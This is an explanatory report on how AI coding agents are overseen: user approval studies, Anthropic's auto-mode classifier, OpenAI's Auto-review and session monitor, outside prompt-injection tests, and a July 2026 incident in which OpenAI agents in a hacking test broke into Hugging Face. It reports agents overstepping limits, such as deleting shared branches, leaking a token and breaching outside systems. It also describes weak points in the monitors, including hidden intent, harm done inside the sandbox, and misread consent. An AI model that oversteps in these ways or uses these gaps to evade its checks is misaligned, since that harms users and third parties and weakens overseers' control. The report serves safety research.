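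Letting users set rules in advance does not avoid the problem if the rules still lead to an approval prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. The experiment compared approval of each action, review by a model, and rules that users wrote about which consequences were acceptable. The rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either alternative. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", and when asked, they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

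### Experts who adopted an agent's opinion

The decision to approve or reject a dangerous command has a right answer, but many of the decisions that people keep for themselves do not. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. The study behind it, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested whether experts really make these decisions.

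Fifty people who work in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. They had to estimate how an advisory programme had affected farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

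The study's participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, people who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

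The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's positions on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. It suggests that someone who reviews only the final recommendation steps in too late, because earlier choices largely determine it.

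When the participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This makes it harder for people to answer for a decision. For example, an analyst could sign a report and defend it fluently to a board without having weighed the alternative.

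Both options were defensible each time, so following the agent was not an error and does not show that the experts accepted bad work. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, the data were synthetic, and the agent had instructions to take a side. According to KIberblick, an agent without such instructions still chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary agents could also steer many users the same way. The analyses were also better with the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, although the comparison was not randomised.

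### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that the problem will get worse with use because users lose skill, as Bainbridge described in 1983. They also describe a feedback loop in training. Developers often treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals rewards confident, easily skimmed summaries, which further weakens the next round of review.

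The paper relies on decades of automation research and early studies of AI use, and has no experiment of its own. Anthropic's experiment cannot confirm a lasting loss of skill because it measured a decline within a session, which could disappear after a night's sleep. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence against such a loss, since participants with more experience with agents were no worse at resolving silent defects than those with less. However, it compared only 36 people at one point in time, so it could easily have missed a slow decline.

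Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that users can evaluate a document from a search engine at leisure, but must authorise an agent's action in the middle of a long plan. Better explanations would not solve the problem, they argue, because reading them takes the same attention that is already running out.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and reviewing a finished batch of related changes instead of each step. They also recommend planting known errors to see whether the reviewer notices, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Planted errors would make bad cases less rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user sees 50 prompts a day, the user sees a real danger about once in 20 working days. Planting one dangerous command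 a day would raise the total over that period from 1 to 21. Planting several per person would also show whether a few reviewers are careful even though the average catch rate is low. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge employees, and that people may learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

### The case for keeping people

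Users reject 39% of plans in Claude Code, which is the best evidence for human judgment there. A plan describes in ordinary language what Claude intends to do, and the user knows best whether that is what they wanted. A permission prompt often requires the user to judge the side effects of a line of shell code, which many users cannot do without looking something up. People reject plans 13 times as often as commands, possibly because they are saving their attention for the question they can answer. On this view, the 13.6% results from asking people the wrong question too many times, and is weak evidence of how well they would review a few important decisions.

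The survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* fits this view. It found that 76.6% of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, 63.6% look more closely when a request is unexpected, and 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary. But users can check a deletion more carefully only if they notice it, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

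People have also stopped serious attacks. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident disclosed in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During a cybersecurity evaluation with some safety filters turned off, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but a human reviewer caught it. The institute said that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, made the difference between failure and success.

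One success is not enough to estimate a catch rate, and a similar attack that got past a reviewer might never be discovered. Still, the reviewer was examining a proposed change to a real project, which is very different from the position of Anthropic's testers, who saw one more prompt in the middle of a task. Neely advises giving approvers information that does not come from the agent, since an agent can make a convincing case for its own request.

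Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are few and the reviewer knows the system, but Anthropic has published no catch rate for them.

There isn't one for plans either. The experts who followed the agent's leaning were making the kind of choice that a plan contains, and they seldom noticed how much they had taken from the agent. A user who would reject a plan that builds the wrong feature might accept one that builds the right feature on a database the agent happened to prefer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's. A user could do this by writing two or three lines about the approach before asking Claude for a plan. This takes a minute per task, which is less than reading ten prompts at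 ten seconds each.

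## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of the prompt

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow risky actions before they take effect, instead of the user. Anthropic released the first preview on 24 March 2026 and made the mode available to all users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Its March engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains the design and gives its first error rates. Nearly all the figures on auto mode come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check how the company chose or labelled its test cases.

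Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. All three were trying to help but went further than the user intended. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch this kind of overreach, along with honest mistakes such as taking a shared server for a test server. The classifier should also block harmful actions that result from prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads divert it from the user's task.

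### One task, step by step

Suppose a user types "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they are added to the main code. The agent reads several files, edits two of them, runs the tests and combines a dozen saved changes into two. It then tries to replace the branch on the server with its new version.

The first steps never reach the classifier. Reading and searching cannot change anything, so the tools for them are on a fixed list of safe tools that are always allowed. Edits inside the project folder are also allowed, because the user can inspect and undo them later with version control, which records each change to the code.

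The user's own rules can let other steps skip the classifier, such as one exact test command. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow almost any code, such as one for every command that begins with "python", because it would let the commands that can do the most damage skip the classifier too. Auto mode restores these rules when the user leaves the mode.

The last step is a forced push, a command that overwrites the branch's history on the server. No rule covers it, so it goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage gives only a yes or no answer on whether to block the action, and its instructions are to lean towards blocking. If the answer is no, the command runs. Otherwise, a second stage examines the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the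 first one's computation.

The second stage checks the action against more than twenty rules about what to block, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. It has to judge what a command would do, regardless of how it looks. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, which a user would not see in an ordinary approval prompt.

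If the second stage blocks the forced push, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way instead of working around the block. It could push its tidier version to a new branch and leave the old branch unchanged.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands and edits. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent can use them to persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, for example by claiming that a branch belongs to it. Anthropic also removes the output of the agent's tools, such as the text of files and web pages, because it can contain prompt injections.

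The classifier can often catch a harmful action without access to the output that prompted it. If a hidden instruction in a file leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the action because it would send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned. A separate check scans the output before the agent reads it and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

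Because of this restriction, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or guessed it.

Anthropic also tested two other versions. A classifier given the agent's explanations and the tools' output did worse on overreaching actions. One given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Including the user's messages therefore prevents false alarms but causes some additional misses.

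An agent can also pass part of its task to a second agent, which then gets its instructions from the first agent instead of the user. If a classifier monitored only the second agent, these instructions would look like a user's request, and everything that followed from them would seem authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover, then each action, and finally the finished work. If the last check finds a problem, auto mode only adds a warning to the second agent's report, because the actions have already taken effect.

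### The error rates of the two stages

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

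The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also clears about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first stage flagged. Some increase in misses is unavoidable whenever both tiers must flag an action.

Adding the second stage increases misses but improves precision. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would block 9.3 of them and 849 harmless ones, so only about one block in 92 would be right. Both stages together would block 8.3 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be right. The second stage would therefore let through one more dangerous action and prevent about 810 needless blocks.

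These rates are close to those of the hypothetical two-model chain described earlier, which sent 49 of 10,000 actions to a person. In auto mode, the second stage blocks about 48 of 10,000 actions itself, so nobody has to read them.

The 17% is nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those.

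Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. In a later experiment, 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

### Misses caused by misread consent

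In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One of Anthropic's examples is the request "Clean up the PR". Suppose that a forced push would remove a fix that a colleague added to the same branch an hour ago. The second stage identifies that the command can destroy work, but allows it because it treats the request to clean up as consent.

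But the user asked for a tidy pull request and never mentioned overwriting anything. They may have wanted only a clearer description, or may not know that the colleague's fix exists. An earlier approval can mislead the classifier in the same way. A user who allowed a forced push to one branch has not agreed to a later one on another branch.

Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but as of March it had found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The rules are now stricter. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch, so "You can force-push" does not authorize any force-push. An approval also covers only one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. The 17% figure predates these rules, which should reduce this kind of miss but may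 also block more commands that the user wanted.

Other features of auto mode make consent harder to establish. It encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, even though a question such as "May I overwrite the branch?" would show whether the user consents. A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block actions that break it. But the classifier checks the conversation for that limit each time, so the protection is lost if Claude Code removes the limit when it shortens a long conversation to save space. A fixed rule in the settings does not have this weakness.

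### When the decision returns to the user

When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues. Claude Code shows a notification and lists the blocked action, which the user can then approve. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the usual permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, it would take only about 235, so without the second stage, users with long tasks would soon be clicking "approve" again. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about a company's systems, for example that an unfamiliar server belongs to the company.

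The limits are also meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, but each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version of a command is likely to block similar ones.

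Claude Code prompts the user about some actions regardless of the count. Users can write "ask" rules that force a prompt for particular commands. Commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, also bring up a prompt in the terminal. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command.

Automated runs may have nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. It now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue, so an agent can work through a long task with no person involved. This keeps repeated false alarms from ending an overnight run, but it also removes the only rule that forced an unattended agent to stop after repeated blocks.

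### Nuro's prototype, with a person as the second stage

Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built a version that still used human review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that his prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine ones, about 90% of the total. Anything sensitive went to a person through the messaging service Slack.

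Zhou's prototype is the fuller form of tiered review. Its model escalated about 10% of actions to a person, close to the 8.5% that the first stage of auto mode flags by mistake. The prototype therefore resembles auto mode with a person in place of the second stage.

For 10,000 actions, that person would receive about 1,000 requests, which would take almost three hours to review at ten seconds each. To match auto mode's second stage on overreaching actions, they would have to stop 89% of those that reached them. Anthropic's testers stopped a far smaller share at their prompts, though a queue of sensitive cases might hold a reviewer's attention better.

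Unlike the second stage, the user who gave the task knows what they meant by "clean up the PR". A designer could use this advantage by asking the user only when the second stage detects a danger and has to infer consent. The user would then review the cases that the classifier most often gets wrong, but Anthropic has not counted how many harmless actions they would also have to review.

Vorwerck gives no error rates for the prototype, so we can't tell whether it was safer. Nuro's engineers disliked approval prompts, but the company considered skipping all permissions too dangerous. Zhou shelved the prototype when auto mode came out, and he now runs three or four sessions in parallel, checking on them when he needs to.

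### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In August, Anthropic published a comparison based on real use. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

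Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode's rate was also lower at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

This is better evidence about real work than the experiment with paid testers, but the users chose their own mode. Auto mode was still a preview at the time, and people who try a preview may be more experienced than others. Some users also return to manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each command by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if users review each command well.

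The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions in each group.

Using a model as the grader may also have skewed the comparison in auto mode's favour. The grader had to decide whether the user had asked for the action, which is the question auto mode's classifier most often gets wrong. A harmful action that got past the classifier may well look authorised to another model too, and the grader would then leave it out of the 2.4%. It would be less likely to miss harmful actions that a hurried person approved, because those had not been filtered by a model first. People would have to grade a sample of the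 sessions to measure the bias.

### The test by Apollo Research

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, look for weaknesses. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and threats to safety. A separate outside comparison with Codex dealt with prompt injection.

Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which changed the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

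Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. This figure includes the attacks Anthropic used to make its changes, so the result on the second set is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks. The test did not measure how many more harmless actions the new version blocks.

The figure fell from 17% in March to 7% here, but the two tests used different cases, so the fall is not a trend. Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The March cases arose in ordinary work, where the hard question is often whether the user agreed to an action. A classifier can get better at catching disguised attacks without getting better at judging whether the user agreed.

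### From code to email and documents

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. It has since made auto mode the default on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

The largest change is in Claude Cowork, which uses the same kind of agent for office tasks such as sorting files, preparing spreadsheets and using websites. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, auto mode is becoming the default on all paid plans except Enterprise, where manual approval mostly remains the default.

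Cowork's connectors link Claude to services such as email, and each connector's tools have their own permission settings. In auto mode, a tool set to "Needs approval" can run without asking the user if the automated check finds no risk. A tool set to "Always allow" usually skips both the prompt and the check, unless the connector marks it as destructive. If a user has chosen "Always allow" for a tool that sends email, there may therefore be neither a person nor a model checking what it sends. That setting also removes the prompt in manual mode, so the gap exists in both modes. Claude Code, by contrast, suspends the broadest permissions when auto mode starts.

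Anthropic is also introducing an "Always ask" setting, which restores the permission prompt for a single tool. The user's answer then replaces the automated check.

In Claude Code, the original classifier never received the web pages that the agent read, so hidden instructions on them could not influence it directly. But when Claude uses a browser in Cowork, the check has access to the latest screenshot. It probably needs this, because the position of a click doesn't show what is being clicked. The screenshot may also contain the hostile text that the original design kept out.

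Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* still requires a person's explicit permission in every mode before Claude permanently deletes anything, grants another service access or enters potentially sensitive information on a website.

In Claude Code itself, some rules have become stricter and others looser. The classifier should now never approve some data leaks, even at the user's request, and it checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. The March version blocked pushes straight to the main branch by default, while the current one allows them in the repository where the agent is working but still checks their content for problems such as passwords.

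Anthropic states that the data in its August article are specific to Claude Code, so the error rates do not yet cover the new uses. Version control can undo a bad edit to code, but no similar tool can recall an email to a customer. A classifier trained on the dangers of shell commands also has to judge whether the user would want to send a given message. When work involves money, messages in the user's name or important files, Anthropic advises people to follow Claude's work closely and review it, or to switch back to manual approval.

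Some engineers already follow similar advice. Zhou leaves auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, and reads each comment before it is sent. Evan Magnussen, at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. With exceptions like these, users have only a few actions to review, and they are ones the users can judge. For actions that should never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that blocks them before they reach the classifier. No message from a user or argument from an agent can override this rule.

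## OpenAI's two layers: review before an action and monitoring after it

OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April 2026, a month after Anthropic's first preview of auto mode. Until then, Codex users could either manually approve each request to leave the sandbox or choose Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. With Auto-review, a second agent, rather than the user, judges these requests. OpenAI also monitors its own employees' coding agents with a model that reads whole sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. OpenAI itself produced nearly all the figures on both checks, and outsiders cannot examine how it chose its test cases.

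### How Auto-review judges a request

When Codex needs a package from the internet, which the sandbox blocks, it asks for permission. The request goes to the reviewer, another Codex agent that only reviews such requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, lists other triggers for review, such as an edit outside the permitted folders or a visit to a new website. Anything the sandbox allows runs without review.

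The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls with their output, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Because it sees tool output, unlike Claude Code's classifier, it can check whether an agent that wants to cancel a job looked up the job's ID or guessed it. But tool output can also expose the reviewer to hostile text from a file or web page, which is why Anthropic keeps that output from its classifier.

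If the reviewer denies an action, Codex gets the reason and an instruction not to try to get the same result another way. It must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops working on the user's request. An unattended Claude Code run, by contrast, now continues after repeated blocks.

The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again if its policy does not allow users to override that kind of denial. To run such an action, the user would have to change the policy or leave Auto-review.

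### Where the 200-fold reduction comes from

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual mode would have interrupted the user 720 times and Auto-review 3 times, a 240-fold difference.

Codex's ability to recover from a denial accounts for part of this reduction. If all seven denials had gone to the user, the reduction would have been about 103-fold. The ratio also changes a lot with small changes in the number of stops. With five stops instead of three, it would have been 144.

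The comparison assumes a user who answers every request. Someone who had already allowed all commands beginning with "python" would have seen fewer prompts in manual mode, so Auto-review would save them less time. It would not make those commands safer either because, as OpenAI warns, broad rules often remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to guard.

### What the catch rates measure

OpenAI tested safety mainly on synthetic cases and usability on real requests from March 2026.

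| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions | Unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% denied |
| Prompt injection, three categories | Running an attacker's code, leaking secrets, uploading data | 99.3% denied |
| Prompt injection, all categories | The same, plus destructive deletions and tampering with data | 90.2% denied |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | Whole sessions, with at least one denial counting as a catch | 96.1% caught |
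| Real requests | Requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |

The prompt injection results show how much a catch rate depends on which cases count as dangerous. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the additional missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed with that judgment. A company that considers every unrequested deletion dangerous should expect a catch rate closer to 90% than 99%.

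A reviewer can also look better when measured on whole sessions than on single actions. If a session contained five dangerous actions and the reviewer had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would deny at least one 97% of the time. But any dangerous actions it missed before that denial might already have caused damage.

On real traffic, the reviewer denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved. In the snapshot, it denied 7 of 720, or 1.0%. Because these rates are so close, most of the seven denials may have been for actions a user would have allowed. That would not necessarily make them false alarms, because people often approve prompts by habit.

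OpenAI did not measure how many of the same cases human reviewers would have stopped, so its results cannot show whether Auto-review is safer than asking the user to approve actions. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but in a different test, so the gap between that figure and OpenAI's 90.3% may partly reflect the different cases.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In their attack tests, people and models misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also do not claim that it protects against a model that hides its intent. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. In the snapshot, 93% of actions ran there.

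### An outside test of Codex and Claude Code

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products with prompt injections. It used 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data, and ran each ten times per model. Anthropic published the results in August.

| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
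|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% (auto mode) |

For Codex, these percentages correspond to 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts. Auto-review thus reduced successful attacks by about 69%, a substantial benefit but far below the 99.3% catch rate in OpenAI's own test. This may be because an attack reaches the reviewer only after it has worked on the agent, and a reviewer from the same company may be vulnerable to the same attacks. Some attacks may also have succeeded without triggering a review.

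Most of the gap between the products comes from the agents. Claude resisted nearly all the attacks without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. A drop from two to zero reveals little about how good auto mode's classifier is. Auto-review had a much harder job in this test and may have stopped far more attacks.

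The 720 attempts also repeat only 72 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 720 separate scenarios would. The 42 successes against Codex could have come from as few as five scenarios. If each scenario always ended the same way, zero successes in 72 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 4%.

Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which was not among those tested, and did not show the scenarios to Anthropic. It used its own software to connect both products to a browser, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, and the results may not apply to that version.

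Other attacks have bypassed both products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes one that also worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 5, one of the models with no failures in the Trajectory Labs test.

### A model that reads the sessions afterwards

OpenAI's session monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported in March that the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to examine the agent's actions and internal reasoning. The monitor covers nearly all internal coding sessions and is meant to get serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

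The monitor can therefore find things that Auto-review cannot. A model that words a harmful request innocently may still reveal the request's purpose in its reasoning. The monitor also covers work inside the sandbox. But both checks used GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI described them, so they may miss the same problems.

According to Tarre, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. If the total was between 10 and 50 million sessions, between one session in 10,000 and one in 50,000 led to a moderate alert. These alerts averaged six or seven a day, few enough for one person to read each closely.

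Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so there were fewer real problems than alerts. There may have been no top-level alerts because nothing that serious happened, or because the monitor missed a serious case or rated it too low.

OpenAI (2026) described in May how its security team also uses a model to prepare cases for people. When security software flags unusual Codex activity on an employee's computer, a triage agent examines the original request, the approvals and the results, then gives the team its analysis. The logs can help a person tell an attack from a clumsy but harmless command, though someone who reads the agent's explanation first may be inclined to accept it.

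### What agreement with staff reports can show

The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported themselves. This is a useful minimum standard, but it does not give a catch rate, because it leaves out every case that both the employees and the monitor missed.

Suppose there were 100 bad sessions. In 20, the agent did obvious harm, such as deleting a folder, and in the other 80 the harm was hard to see. Employees reported 10 of the obvious cases. The monitor flagged all 20 obvious cases and 10 of the other 80. It would have caught every case that employees reported, but only 30% of all the bad sessions.

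Employees and the monitor probably do not notice problems independently, because an obvious problem is easier for both to notice. This dependence makes their agreement weaker evidence.

OpenAI could get a better estimate by planting sessions with known problems, including some designed to escape the monitor. Reading random samples of unflagged sessions would be less practical, because if one in 10,000 were bad, people would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

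### How blocking before differs from reviewing after

Auto-review can prevent harm, while a review after the session can only limit or repair it. The difference matters most for irreversible actions. If an agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, a person who learns of it 30 minutes later can change a password or warn the customer, but cannot take the records back.

Reviewing afterwards also has advantages. A check before an action has to be quick because the agent is waiting, while a later check can take longer and use the whole session. A false alarm in a later check takes up the investigator's time but doesn't interrupt the work, as one before an action would.

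A check that interrupts programmers needs good precision for another reason. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain, people bypass a noisy check. For OpenAI's automated code reviewer, they therefore accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms. If P is the chance that a comment is correct, they want comments with a high value of:

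P × cost saved − cost of human checking − (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, each comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If a correct alert prevented damage worth 1,000 minutes of work, the threshold would fall to 1.5%. A monitor for serious misbehaviour can therefore be useful even if only one in 60 of its alerts is right, as long as people keep reading them.

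Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. A second check can increase this risk if employees read less carefully because they expect the monitor to find what they miss.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. For a model that works for hours or days, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the session as it runs. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

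This combines a view of the whole session with the power to stop it before it ends. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. However, OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

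### When people noticed the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents for the evaluator METR and for Redwood Research, but did not cover OpenAI's own investigation.

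| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents behaving in ways they were not allowed to | The report mentions no halt |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage | Staff took the affected system offline that day, and tests resumed on 7 July |
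| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool raised an alert | Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence of a link to Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs six days after it ended. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had by then detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

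In this incident, OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and its session monitoring had concentrated on coding work, not on research tests like this one. The incident therefore did not test Auto-review or the monitor for internal coding sessions, and the 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of sessions are not evidence about research tests, where the serious failure occurred.

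The share of dangerous activity that the system stops is its coverage multiplied by the catch rate at each later step. If monitoring covers 60% of dangerous activity, the model flags 90% of the covered activity, and people act correctly on 90% of the flags, the system stops about 49%. Better models cannot raise that figure above 60% unless the company extends the coverage.

The human tier also failed. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, people investigated an alert, found the source and let the test continue. The alert may have been easier to dismiss because suspicious activity is normal in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and the company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

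OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. OpenAI ran these tests on a known incident, after improving its monitoring with hindsight. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the runs, and no one did so on 27 June.

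### A pause unless people can rule out danger

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts now page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, the agents remained active on OpenAI's systems for more than five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops.

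The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop. It still depends on judgment, since a team that wrongly decides an alert is harmless can let the work continue. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond.

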